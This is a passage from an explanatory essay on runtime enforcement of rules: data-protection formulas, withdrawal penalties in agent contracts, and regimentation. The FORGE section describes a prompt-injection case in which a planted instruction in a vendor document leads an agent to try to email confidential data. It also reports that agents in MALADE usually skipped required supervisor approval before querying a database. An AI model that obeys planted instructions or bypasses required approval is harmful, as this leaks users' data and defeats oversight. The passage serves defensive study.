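The box means "at all times", and the diamond with its interval means "at some point in the next 30 days". The variables stand for a category of data, a particular item and a user. In their example a user requests a deletion on day 10, and the system reports nothing more until day 50. WhyEnf handles this as follows:

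1. On day 10 the system reports the request. WhyEnf can't suppress a request, and deletion isn't urgent yet, so it stores an obligation to have the item deleted within 30 days.
2. On day 11 the obligation has 29 days left. WhyEnf sends no command, and does the same every day up to day 39.
3. On day 40 no days are left. Before the clock moves to day 41, WhyEnf sends a proactive command and the system deletes the item.
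4. On day 50 the system reports that it is using some other data. The rule already holds, so WhyEnf changes nothing.

If the company had deleted the item on day 25, the obligation would have ended and WhyEnf would not have intervened. The company can choose any day in the period to delete the item, and loses only the option of not deleting it.

Transparency protects the company's choice of day because every choice complies with the rule, but it does not protect a violation, even a useful one. Suppose that on day 35 a court orders the company to keep the item as evidence. Keeping it past day 40 breaks the rule as written, so a sound enforcer has to delete it, even if the enforcer is also transparent. The designer could add an exception for court orders, but would have to think of it before the order arrived.

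### Checking a rule piece by piece

WhyEnf checks a rule by taking it apart. For each part, it determines whether the enforcer can make that part true or make it false. It begins with single events, whose powers the designer has listed, and combines them as follows:

- **Negation** swaps the two powers. To make "not A" true, the enforcer has to make A false.
- **Conjunction** is harder to bring about than to prevent. To make "A and B" true, the enforcer needs the power to make both true, but to make it false, power over either one is enough.
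- **"There exists"** works in a similar way. To make "A holds for some value" true, the enforcer needs only one value. To make it false, it has to prevent A for every value, so WhyEnf requires that the relevant values already appear in the rule or in the record of events.
- **Deadlines** must be finite if the enforcer is to bring something about. To make "A happens within *b* days" true, it can wait until the last moment and then cause A. To make "A eventually happens" false, it needs no deadline, because it can go on suppressing A forever.

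The erasure rule passes this check. It forbids a deletion request from going 30 days without a deletion, so the enforcer has to prevent two things from occurring together, and control over either one is enough. It can't stop the request, but it can ensure that a deletion follows, because deletion is causable and the deadline is finite. The request also specifies the item and the user, so the enforcer can identify what to delete. If the engineers had not provided an interface for deleting items, the enforcer would have controlled neither part and the rule would have failed the check.

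Hublet and colleagues took seven data-protection rules from earlier research, and WhyEnf accepted six of them without rewriting. The exception was data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs. Its formula required the system to eventually use whatever it collected. The enforcer could not guarantee this because it could block data use but not cause it, and it could not stop the collection. Letting the enforcer cause data use would have made the formula enforceable, but the enforcer could then have satisfied it by using each item for no reason.

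WhyEnf's check can also reject a rule that software could guarantee. In their 2022 paper, Hublet and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide enforceability for every rule, even among rules that don't depend on the future. They also proved that a designer can, in principle, rewrite each enforceable rule of this kind in a form that makes its enforceability obvious. In this form, every description of a violation includes either a suppressable action that happens or a causable action that fails to happen, so the enforcer can prevent the violation by suppressing the first or causing the second. Finding the right form may take a person some work.

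### When the enforcer chooses a value

The rule for "there exists" can let software meet a requirement with a made-up value. Suppose a conference requires that every submitted paper receive some score within 30 days, and its software can enter scores. This requirement passes WhyEnf's check because the enforcer only has to enter a score to make "there exists a score" true. WhyEnf's algorithm always uses the value 0 in such cases, so if the referee hasn't responded by the thirtieth day, the paper gets a 0.

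The enforcer is sound, because every paper gets a score on time, and transparent, because it never changes a punctual referee's score. But the conference organisers wanted the referee's judgement, and the formula requires only a number. A rule that left the auctioneer free to choose the next price would have the same problem. The erasure rule avoids it because the request specifies every detail of the deletion.

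A designer can guard against such substitutions when listing the software's powers. Although the conference's software can write a score into the database, the designer may list scores as something it can only observe. The rule then fails the check, and the designer knows to rely on something else, such as reminders, penalties or a second referee.

### Rules without a deadline

One of the six rules that WhyEnf accepted requires the system to delete all collected data eventually. Because the rule sets no deadline, an enforcer that acted only at the last moment would never delete anything. Hublet and colleagues have the designer choose a limit, say 365 days, and enforce the stricter rule. This is sound but not transparent, because it would force a company that planned to delete the data on day 400 to do so earlier, even though the original rule allows the delay.

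It has been proved that only safety properties, rules whose violations can each be identified at a definite point, can have a transparent enforcer, one that doesn't interfere with agents who would comply anyway. Suppose a seller must either refund a buyer today or eventually ship the goods, and the software can pay the refund but can't ship anything. The software can't determine today whether the seller will ship, so it must pay the refund at once to guarantee the rule, even if the seller was about to send the parcel. A designer could avoid this by requiring the seller to ship the goods or refund the buyer within seven days. The software could then wait until the seventh day and pay only if the goods had not been shipped.

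Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, reached a related result for regimentation in multi-agent systems. After each step, their enforcer, called a guard, determines which next states of the system to allow, but it can't cause anything itself. A guard enforces a norm perfectly if it allows every course of events that complies with the norm and no others.

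Their example has only two states, which can be read as "unpaid" and "paid". At each step an unpaid agent can pay or wait, and a paid agent stays paid. The norm requires the agent to pay eventually. An agent that waits any finite number of steps before paying has complied, so a perfect guard must allow waiting at every step. But this also allows the agent to wait forever, which violates the norm. No perfect guard can therefore exist, even with unlimited computing power. An imperfect guard can still enforce the norm by making the agent pay at once or after a fixed number of steps, but this takes away permissible choices.

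Safety norms do have perfect guards, provided the guard looks far enough ahead. Another of Alechina and colleagues' examples can be pictured as a robot at a junction. The right-hand path is safe, but the left-hand path is one-way and leads into a forbidden room on the third step. A guard that looks three steps ahead detects the room and blocks the left turn. A guard that looks only two steps ahead lets the robot turn left and detects the room one step later. It then blocks the only way forward, which prevents the violation but brings the system to a halt.

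A guard may need to look ahead as far as the longest path through the system that never repeats a state. For many safety norms, however, the designer can list in advance every state from which a violation is inevitable, so the guard only has to check whether the next state is on the list. An algorithm by Alechina and colleagues finds these states in time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions between them.

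All this assumes a complete description of what the system can do. In an electronic institution such as AMELI, the protocols specify every message the agents can send, even though nobody knows how the agents choose among them. No comparable description exists for what the participants do outside the institution.

### Does the formula match the rule?

A guarantee is worth little if the formula misstates the rule. In their work on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, Hublet and colleagues set four requirements. Software must be able to enforce the formula, engineers must be able to give the system the powers that the check assumes, the formula must express an acceptable reading of the law, and both lawyers and programmers must be able to understand it. WhyEnf can test only the first requirement, so people have to judge the other three.

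They tried this on DAPRECO, an existing collection of formulas meant to cover most of the GDPR. Article 7(1) requires a company that relies on a person's consent to be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. The DAPRECO formula imposed this duty only if the person consented at the moment the company processed the data, so a company relying on consent given a year earlier would not have had to demonstrate it. Legal experts had helped validate the formula and missed the error.

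Hublet and colleagues corrected the formula to cover earlier consent, and WhyEnf confirmed that software could enforce it transparently by blocking any processing for which the company could not demonstrate consent. But blocking the processing would also satisfy the faulty formula, so an enforceability check would not have exposed the mistake. Their own study involved no legal experts, so the corrected formulas may not fully match the law.

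When a rule fails the check, they suggest giving the software more powers, rewriting the formula or redefining the events, starting with whichever needs the smallest change. Any change must preserve the meaning of the law. For example, giving the software the power to use data would have made the failed data minimisation formula enforceable but defeated the rule's purpose.

### EnfGuard

The group's 2025 paper introduces EnfGuard, which, unlike WhyEnf, can handle rules that involve counting, averages or calculations. One of the paper's example rules requires an alert whenever a data centre's servers have rebooted unexpectedly so often in the past half hour that a statistical test marks the centre as an outlier.

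When a rule involves calculation, the enforcer's own actions can trigger it again. For example, if every alert had to trigger a longer alert, the enforcer would never finish. EnfGuard rejects such rules in advance.

Hublet and colleagues tested EnfGuard on 39 rules, covering data protection, a Nokia data-collection project, a large distributed computing platform, fraud detection and outlier detection. EnfGuard supported all 39, compared with 17 for WhyEnf and 7 for the group's 2022 tool. It kept up with real time for every rule except one from the computing platform. It could process 1,000 to 14,000 events a second under simpler rules, and 20 to 200 where it had to calculate or intervene often. In most cases its slowest reply took less than 20 milliseconds.

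The tests replayed recorded or artificial logs through the enforcer, so they measured its speed but not whether a live system would carry out its commands. They provide a value for δ<sub>E</sub> in the speed condition above, but whoever installs the tool has to determine the system and network delays.

### FORGE and language-model agents

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies runtime enforcement to agents built on large language models. Its tool, FORGE, intercepts each action an agent attempts, such as sending an email, and checks it against a policy written in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. These checks don't rely on assumptions about how the agent reasons.

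Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to email the data. FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others. The policy forbids any external message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. This email depends on both, so FORGE blocks it and sends the agent the reason. An email that depended only on public documents would go through.

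The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first, complete mediation, is that every action covered by the policy passes through FORGE before it takes effect. This assumption fails if an agent's code opens a network connection that FORGE doesn't monitor. The second, faithful observation, is that FORGE receives correct information about events, identities and influences. This is hard to achieve in an open system because FORGE collects its information from inside the software that runs the agent. A marketplace operator could check the messages that reached its own servers but would not see which documents had influenced an outsider's agent.

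Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, which measures resistance to planted instructions; τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service under detailed company rules; and MALADE, a group of agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes.

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
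| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 72.5% | 63.8% |
| τ²-Bench, airline: tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| τ²-Bench, retail: tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| MALADE: unauthorised database queries in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| MALADE: correct answers | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

In MALADE, the agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, they usually skipped this step. FORGE blocked their queries until they had approval, and they then finished the job. FORGE can only allow or block an action, so it can't carry out a neglected duty for an agent, as WhyEnf can. Instead, it made approval a condition for the queries the agents were trying to run, much as the electronic fish market lets buyers leave only after they have paid.

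The airline results improved for a similar reason. A blocked agent received an explanation and could try again. In the cases where FORGE blocked at least one action, the success rate rose by 31 percentage points. The benefit depended on the model. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81%.

In the AgentDojo test, guaranteeing the rules lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed by 21 percentage points, even with no attack under way. A stricter policy, which forbade consequential actions once the agent had seen any untrusted content, cut that share to 33.2%. Some of the loss may come from FORGE treating an event as dependent on everything that might have affected it. But the large gap between the two policies suggests that much of the loss came from rules that prohibited actions the user's legitimate task required. The test used GPT-4o,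 an old model by now, so current agents might fall for fewer attacks or recover better from a block.

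## What do agents lose when they cannot break a commitment?

FORGE's rules blocked actions that some tasks had needed from the start. A sensible commitment can also become costly later, if the agent receives a better offer. Suppose a seller in the camera marketplace can supply a camera at a cost of 60 and promises it for 80 to a buyer who values it at 100. Each gains 20, for a total surplus of 40. Before delivery, a second buyer offers the seller *r* for the same camera.

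If the marketplace forces delivery, the seller must turn down *r*, however large it is. Suppose instead that the seller can withdraw by paying the first buyer a penalty *d*. Keeping the promise earns the seller 80 − 60 = 20, and switching earns *r* − *d* − 60. The seller therefore switches only if *r* exceeds 80 + *d*. The table shows the total surplus for three offers, assuming the second buyer offers everything the camera is worth to them.

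| Penalty | Seller switches if the offer exceeds | Surplus, offer of 90 | Surplus, offer of 120 | Surplus, offer of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| 60 | 140 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Forced delivery | never | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With a penalty of 5, an offer of 90 causes a wasteful switch. The seller gains 5 by leaving, but the first buyer receives only 5 instead of gaining 20. With a penalty of 60, the seller turns down every offer between 100 and 140, even though the camera would be worth more to the second buyer. Forcing delivery has the same effect as setting an unlimited penalty.

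A penalty of 20 works best because it equals the first buyer's loss if the seller backs out, 100 − 80. The seller then switches exactly when the second buyer's offer, *r*, exceeds the first buyer's value of 100. The seller still won't switch to a second buyer who values the camera at 150 but offers only 95, though that buyer has good reason to offer more.

Now suppose a buyer who values the camera at 150 offers 140 with probability 0.3, and otherwise no offer comes. With *d* = 20, the expected total surplus is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55, compared with 40 under forced delivery.

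The first buyer gets 20 either way, so the extra 15 goes to the seller and the second buyer. But the seller can share it with the first buyer by agreeing to a price of 74 and a penalty of 26. The seller still switches only for offers above 100. The first buyer gains 26 whatever happens, and the seller expects to gain 26, so both do better than under the binding contract. They have to change the price and the penalty together, because at a price of 74 and a penalty of 20, the seller would switch for an offer of 95.

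### Levelled-commitment contracts

Sandholm and Lesser (2001) developed this idea in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* for software agents that negotiate on behalf of different organisations. A levelled-commitment contract specifies a task, its price, and a withdrawal penalty for both the contractor, who pays for the task, and the contractee, who does it. Either agent can leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other, without asking permission or giving a reason.

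Earlier negotiation systems for self-interested agents mostly treated contracts as binding, while systems of cooperative agents were more flexible. In the contract net protocol, an early method for distributing tasks among programs, an agent could cancel a task that another had half finished. The wasted effort was acceptable because both agents were working towards the same goal. When agents are self-interested, the wasted effort is a loss to the one that did the work, so the agent that withdraws has to pay.

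A contract could instead list the events that cancel each duty. Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with these contingency contracts. The principals may not know all the relevant events, the number of combinations can become very large, and an agent that alone observes an event may lie about it. With a penalty, the seller can get out of the contract by paying 20 and doesn't have to prove that anybody offered 140.

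An agent that withdraws and pays the penalty is using an option in the contract, so whether it has violated anything depends partly on how we define a violation. The software can also make the payment unavoidable while leaving the agent free not to deliver. A marketplace could take the seller's penalty from a deposit, much as the fish auction draws on its buyers' credit. Without a deposit, a seller with no money could disappear without paying.

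Sandholm and Lesser proved that the best levelled-commitment contract is never worse than a binding one, as long as outside offers have some limit. The agents can always set penalties so high that nobody withdraws. They also proved that some levelled-commitment contract gives both agents a higher expected payoff than any given binding contract if either of two conditions holds:

- The contractor has some chance of finding a price below what the contractee expects to earn elsewhere.
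- The contractee has some chance of an offer above what the contractor expects to pay elsewhere.

The proof works the same way as the price of 74 and the penalty of 26. The agent that may leave gives up part of its expected gain so that the other agent receives a slightly higher payoff in either case.

The option to withdraw can even make a deal possible when no binding contract would be acceptable to both sides. In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, the contractor's best outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the contractee's best outside payment anything from 0 to 110. The contractor expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the contractee expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both. With a contract price of 52.5 and withdrawal penalties of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee, the contractor's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the contractee's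 expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7. Both gain because each has a reasonable price to fall back on and can still pay the penalty and leave for an unusually good offer.

These results assume that an agent still has an acceptable alternative when its partner breaks the contract. Sandholm and Lesser also analyse a contractee that must turn down a guaranteed outside offer before the contractor learns its own options. If the contractee's remaining fallback is poor enough, no levelled-commitment contract improves on a binding one. In that case, a contractor that leaves to save money costs the contractee more than the contractor saves.

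### Waiting for the other side to withdraw

In the camera example, only the seller expects new offers. When both sides may receive them, each has a reason to wait for the other to withdraw, because an agent whose partner withdraws first is released from the contract and collects a penalty instead of paying one.

In Sandholm and Lesser's example, the contractee has to decide first whether to withdraw. If it has an outside offer of 80, it would keep 60 after paying the withdrawal penalty of 20, which is more than the contract price of 52.5. But the contractor will withdraw if it has found a price below 22.5, which has a probability of 0.225. The contractee would then receive the outside offer of 80 plus a penalty of 30 from the contractor, for a total of 110. Waiting is worth 0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5, or about 65.4, which is more than 60, so the contractee waits. With probability 0.775, the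 contractor stays and the contractee has to do the task for 52.5.

An agent that ignored this possibility would withdraw for any offer above 72.5, but the strategic contractee withdraws only for offers above 87.0. Together, the two agents expect to gain about 10.9 compared with having no contract. They would gain about 12.8 if the contractee withdrew for every offer above 72.5, so the higher threshold reduces their joint gain by roughly 15%.

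Badly chosen penalties can make the loss much larger. Sandholm and Lesser point out that high penalties can make agents so reluctant to leave a contract that the result is arbitrarily far from the best one. This reluctance also depends on the procedure. For a given contract, an agent is most reluctant when it has to decide before the other, less reluctant when both decide at once, and least reluctant if neither pays when both withdraw. But they also report a later proof that all three procedures give risk-neutral agents the same total payoff once the price and penalties are optimal for each procedure.

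### How high should the penalty be?

Sandholm, Sikka and Norden (1999), in *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts*, provided algorithms for calculating the best penalty for breaking a commitment, but the agents have to know how likely each side is to get different outside offers. Simulations give a rougher guide for larger markets.

Andersson and Sandholm (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts with Myopic and Strategic Agents*, compared penalties for withdrawal across sequences of contracts. Some agents looked ahead, while others considered only their immediate gain. In every setting the best penalties were low but above zero, and contracts with these penalties outperformed both binding contracts and contracts that agents could leave for free.

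An and Lesser (2011), in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, simulated markets with 2 to 20 agents on each side. They divided the agents' total cost by the lowest cost that any allocation of tasks could have achieved, so lower ratios are better. Agents that considered only their immediate gain had these average ratios:

| Penalty | Cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 2.62 |
| 20 | 2.53 |
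| 40 | 2.65 |
| Proposed with each offer | 2.16 |

Agents withdrew four times as often with no penalty as with a penalty of 10. Raising the penalty from 20 to 40 did much less harm than abolishing it, so too little commitment was a bigger problem in this market than too much.

The best results came when the contractor proposed a penalty along with the price. An and Lesser attribute this to the agents' wider choice of offers. For the agents in the table, however, "negotiation" meant that the contractor calculated the penalty with a fixed formula that required more commitment when the price was low, so some of the improvement may come from the formula. Agents that looked ahead chose their own penalties, and negotiation helped them less, with a ratio of 3.11 against 3.57 for the best fixed penalty.

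Withdrawals can also spread. A buyer who loses a camera because the seller withdraws may have to withdraw from a contract to resell it, and agents may repeatedly leave contracts and sign them again. Andersson and Sandholm (1998), in *Leveled Commitment Contracting among Myopic Individually Rational Agents*, found that penalties prevent endless loops if they rise over time on a clock that all the agents share, but that separate clocks can't guarantee this.

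### Efficient breach and specific performance

Lawyers and economists have a similar debate about human contracts. An efficient breach leaves the parties better off in total than performance would, as when the seller pays the first buyer 20 and sells the camera for 140. The usual remedy in common-law countries allows for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*, courts normally award the disappointed party money that approximates what performance was worth to them. In the camera example, that is the penalty of 20.

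The alternative to money damages is specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. It is the closest legal counterpart to forced delivery, although a person can still disobey a court. *Renegotiation and Specific Performance* (Lewis, Perry and Sappington, 1989) explains that American courts generally reserve it for cases where money is an inadequate substitute, such as contracts for land or heirlooms.

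Shavell (2006), in *Specific Performance Versus Damages for Breach of Contract*, argues that the better remedy depends on the type of contract. Parties to a contract for producing goods would tend to prefer damages, because specific performance forces the seller to produce even when costs turn out to be high. If the cost of supplying the camera rose to 160, the seller would have to spend 160 on something the buyer values at 100. With a penalty of 20, the seller would pay the penalty instead of delivering. For contracts that transfer existing property, such as a house that is already built, Shavell finds that parties would often prefer specific performance, because there is no production cost left to rise.

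Continuing to run a loss-making business raises the same problem as rising production costs. Friedmann's *Economic Aspects of Damages and Specific Performance Compared* discusses an English case about a supermarket that was the main attraction of a shopping centre. The operator had a 35-year lease but closed the shop a few years into it, along with other unprofitable branches. A majority of the Court of Appeal ordered specific performance, but the House of Lords reversed the decision.

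Other scholars want courts to order performance more often. Ulen (1984), in *The Efficiency of Specific Performance*, concludes that ordering performance is more likely to be efficient than any form of damages when the contract doesn't name a remedy. Lewis and colleagues also cite an argument by Schwartz that damages are typically too low, because buyers find it hard to recover the cost of delays and searching for substitutes. If a court awarded the camera buyer 5 when the real loss was 20, sellers would make the wasteful switches in the first row of the table.

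Cotton contracts from the mid-1970s show another way a penalty can be too low. Lewis and colleagues report that many American farmers had agreed to deliver cotton at 30 cents a pound, then defaulted when the market price approached a dollar. Most courts ordered them to deliver. The cotton had also become more valuable to the original buyers, who would have had to pay nearly a dollar a pound to replace it. Letting the farmers out of their contracts for a small payment would mainly have moved money from the buyers to the farmers.

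A fixed penalty of 10 cents a pound would have let every farmer out of the contract. Sandholm and Lesser's model leaves out such cases by assuming that the two sides' outside offers vary independently. They mention that a contract could tie the penalty to outside events, such as the market price of cotton in this case, so that a farmer who left would have owed about 70 cents a pound.

### Why not ask the creditor for a release?

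Under forced delivery, the camera can still go to the buyer who offers 140, because the first buyer can agree to release the seller. Switching gains the seller 60 and costs the first buyer 20, so any payment between 20 and 60 from the seller to the first buyer leaves both better off. The first buyer could also take delivery and resell the camera. If such bargains always succeeded at no cost, the expected surplus would be 55 under forced delivery as well. Bargaining would then have an advantage over a penalty, since the designer wouldn't need to know what the camera is worth to the first buyer.

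A release requires rules that let the creditor cancel the duty, and software that checks for a cancellation before it forces delivery. Negotiating the release also takes time, and the second buyer may not wait. Software agents can exchange offers quickly, so the delay matters most when a principal has to approve the release or the market moves as fast as the Catalan fish auctions. Sandholm and Lesser emphasise that an agent can withdraw from a levelled-commitment contract without any negotiation.

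Speed doesn't help when the agents have different information. Suppose the first buyer knows that the seller has a new offer but not whether it is 110 or 140, which are equally likely. The seller would pay up to 30 for a release if the offer is 110, and up to 60 if it is 140. If the buyer asks for 30, they are certain to gain 10 after accounting for the loss of the camera. If they ask for 60, they gain 40 half the time, or 20 on average. The buyer therefore asks for 60, and a seller with an offer of 110 has to refuse and deliver the camera to the first buyer, who values it less than the new one does.

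Lewis and colleagues analysed a more general version of this problem. In their model, a buyer pays a supplier to stock a product for later delivery. The supplier then learns the product's market price, but the buyer never does. The buyer offers a list of new quantities and payments, and the supplier can choose one or insist on the original contract. In an example where every market price from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the two leave the contract unchanged at prices between 0.25 and 0.75. If the contract were for 150 units, the best quantity at a price of 0.7 might be 130, but the supplier would still deliver 150. At 0.9, the best quantity would be 110, but renegotiation would reduce the delivery only to 120.

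Yet Lewis and colleagues conclude that specific performance can produce more total welfare than damages. The right to pay damages and leave gives the supplier a stronger fallback when market prices are high, which limits the terms the buyer can offer. In their model, the buyer has all the bargaining power and finances the stock, so the conclusion may not carry over to markets where sellers use their own money or make the offers. Still, the model shows that imperfect renegotiation alone doesn't make damages the better remedy.

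A creditor who can refuse a release may also use that power to take most of the gain, which economists call hold-up. The division of the 60 doesn't by itself reduce the total surplus, but it can discourage the seller from looking for better offers. Suppose the seller must spend 5 on a search with a 0.3 chance of finding the buyer who offers 140. With a penalty of 20, the search brings the seller an expected 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is more than it costs. If the first buyer would demand 55 for a release, the search brings only 0.3 × 5 = 1.50, so the seller doesn't search and the expected 15 of extra surplus is lost.

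Hold-up doesn't always have this effect. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) show that a simple fixed-price contract can often give a party the right incentive to invest in a deal. Hold-up makes the investment pay too little in some circumstances, and the remedy for breach makes it pay too much in others, so a well-chosen contract can balance the two effects.

Bargaining over the gain also uses resources. A legal text on Open Casebook describes negotiation between a seller and a first buyer after a breach as a pure loss to society, because it only redistributes money. But it adds that collecting damages also takes negotiation or a lawsuit. A penalty that the marketplace deducts from a deposit avoids most of this negotiation and litigation, although the parties still have to agree on its size at the start.

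Release is hardest to arrange when a debtor has many creditors. Suppose the seller has promised a delivery round to ten customers, each of whom would lose 2 if it were cancelled, and another job would earn the seller 60 more. Cancelling would produce a net gain of 40, but under forced performance all ten customers have to agree. If each independently accepts a reasonable payment with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them accept is only about 35%. If each holds out for 10, they demand 100 in total, which is more than the 60 the seller would gain. With a penalty of 2 per customer, the seller can pay 20 and take the other job without asking anyone's permission. This requires that someone could estimate each customer's loss when the contracts were made.

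## How can forced compliance rule out good outcomes that nobody foresaw?

A designer who sets a withdrawal penalty knows that a better offer may arrive, though not when or how large it will be, and the penalty lets agents withdraw to take it. Fornara and Colombetti worry more broadly that forced compliance may stop agents from doing something useful that the designer never imagined, because the rules happen to forbid it.

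### The argument from hidden goals

The argument takes up only a few lines of their paper. With one implicit step added (the third), it runs as follows:

1. The agents in an open system pursue goals that the designer can't see.
2. The designer therefore can't predict all the useful behaviour that may emerge.
3. Some of this behaviour may break a rule and still leave every participant better off than compliance would.
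4. Regimentation excludes all behaviour that breaks a rule.
5. Regimentation may therefore exclude results that are better for everyone.

The paper concludes that regimentation is often impossible and "sometimes even detrimental". This is a modest claim, and most of the paper is about sanctions that would keep violations rare.

The argument depends most on its third step, and Fornara and Colombetti give no example of it. They cite a 2003 paper by Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge on Gaia, a method for designing multi-agent systems, but Gaia supports less of the argument than the citation suggests. According to *Identify Organizational Rules*, a design guide that summarises part of the method, the designer decides when new agents may enter and what positions they take. The designer also decides which behaviour is a legitimate expression of self-interest and which the organisation must prevent.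 For example, a rule may bar any agent from ever holding both of two particular roles, which could stop an auctioneer from bidding in its own auction.

This advice fits the first step, since it assumes that agents in an open system have their own interests. But it requires the designer to decide in advance what agents must not do and to prevent them from doing it. An agent that pursues its own interests within those limits breaks no rule. Gaia's advice is therefore a reason to write permissive rules, not to let agents break them.

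*Engineering the emergence of norms* (Haynes, Luck and colleagues, 2017), a survey of research on norms that arise without a designer, makes a later version of the argument. It considers large networks of connected devices with different owners. Agents in such a network may have to overcome problems that the designer did not foresee, perhaps with capabilities that nobody envisaged when the system was built. Limiting their autonomy and creativity could then make the system less useful. The survey offers this as a reason to study norms and does not test it.

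The two versions of the argument apply to different kinds of rules. In Fornara and Colombetti's model, agents may do anything that no rule forbids, so an agent with an unforeseen capability can usually use it without violating anything. An electronic institution such as AMELI rejects every message that its protocols don't list, including useful ones that the designer didn't think of. The point about new capabilities is therefore strongest against systems like AMELI. Where the rules list only what is forbidden, the argument applies only to actions that the designer forbade without foreseeing everything they could lead to.

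### Regimentation as deleting transitions

A graph makes the argument more precise. Each point is a state of the system, and each arrow, or transition, is a possible step from one state to the next. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) uses a graph in which each arrow is a joint action, made up of everything the agents do at one moment, because one agent's choice rarely determines what happens next in an open system.

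A designer regiments a prohibition by deleting the forbidden transitions between states. Agents can then no longer reach any state that required one of those transitions, including any the designer didn't know existed.

Let *R* be the set of outcomes that the agents can reach before the deletion and *R*′ the set they can reach afterwards. If every state keeps at least one way forward, so that nobody gets stuck, *R*′ is a subset of *R*. For any measure of welfare *W*,

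max *W* over *R*′ ≤ max *W* over *R*

Deleting arrows can never improve the best outcome within reach. By the same reasoning, it can never make the worst one worse.

Forced compliance can still improve the outcome that agents reach. Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each. If a designer deletes the option to defect, they get 3 each. That outcome was already available, but the players would not have chosen it. Whether to force compliance therefore depends on what agents would do with their extra options, not only on whether the graph contains a better outcome.

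The designer's graph may also differ from the real one. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's well-known example of a rule against vehicles in a park. Bollards at the entrance remove the transitions that would bring a vehicle in. A designer could use model checking, in which a program examines the possible states of a model, to prove that no vehicle will ever enter. But if somebody has a heart attack in the park, an ambulance can't reach them. The proof is still correct, but the model it covers doesn't include heart attacks. The bollards have then endangered someone the rule was meant to keep safe.

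### A forbidden move with an uncertain result

Suppose the camera marketplace requires sellers to book delivery with a listed carrier, and its software won't complete a sale without such a booking. If the seller complies, the buyer and the seller each gain 5, written (5, 5) with the buyer first.

Now a strike slows every listed carrier, and the seller's agent finds an unlisted courier. With probability *p* the courier is reliable, the camera arrives quickly, and both sides gain 8, the seller partly through a good review. Otherwise the courier loses the camera. The buyer then loses 3, while the seller gains 7 by keeping the payment and saving on shipping.

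If the software allowed other bookings, the seller would always use the courier, since both 8 and 7 are more than 5. The expected total payoff would be

16*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 12*p*

Compliance gives a total of 10, so leaving the forbidden move open raises the expected total only if *p* is greater than one half.

The buyer needs better odds than that, because their expected payoff, 8*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 3, exceeds 5 only if *p* is greater than 8/11, or about 0.73. At *p* = 0.6, the expected total rises from 10 to 11.2, but the seller expects 7.6 and the buyer only 3.6. The seller could compensate the buyer and still gain, but nothing in the example requires this. Fornara and Colombetti write of an optimal solution "for all participants", which is a stricter standard than a higher total.

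A fine can help if the seller knows whether the courier is reliable. With a fine *f* for using an unlisted courier, the seller uses a reliable one if 8 − *f* > 5, and an unreliable one if 7 − *f* > 5. Any fine between 2 and 3 therefore deters the seller only from using an unreliable courier. At a fine of 2.5, a seller with a reliable courier pays it and still keeps 5.5. The fine is a transfer to the marketplace, so it doesn't change the total in the table.

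| Chance that the courier is reliable | Forced compliance | Violation free | Fine of 2.5, informed seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 13.6 | 14.8 |

With an informed seller, the fine beats forced compliance at every value of *p* above zero, because only the good violations remain. A seller who knows no more than the marketplace compares 5 with an expected 7 + *p* − *f*, and uses the courier either every time or never. The result is then the same as under free violation or forced compliance, respectively, so the case for penalties in this example depends on the agent knowing something that the designer doesn't.

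It also depends on the seller gaining more from the good violation than from the harmful one. Suppose an unreliable courier is really the seller's friend, who returns the "lost" camera so that the seller can sell it again. The harmful violation now pays the seller 9. Deterring it takes a fine above 4, but any fine above 3 stops the good violation, so no fixed fine can deter the harmful violation and still allow the good one. A fine of 3.5 would have the worst effect, because it would deter honest sellers with good couriers but not the thieves.

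The marketplace could instead charge the seller only when the camera fails to arrive. If the charge were 8, the buyer's loss compared with a lawful delivery, the dishonest seller would keep only 1, while a seller whose courier delivered the camera would pay nothing. The marketplace would have to find out whether the camera arrived and be able to collect the charge.

Fornara and Colombetti's norms leave some room for this kind of judgement. In one of their examples, a professor has to be ready to give exams on any day in the second half of February, and the dean may lower the professor's public reputation if the professor isn't. The norm authorises the dean to do this but doesn't require it, so the dean could overlook an absence that harmed nobody. But Fornara and Colombetti also want some punishments to be certain, which would leave officials no discretion over those violations.

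### Unforeseen results can also be bad

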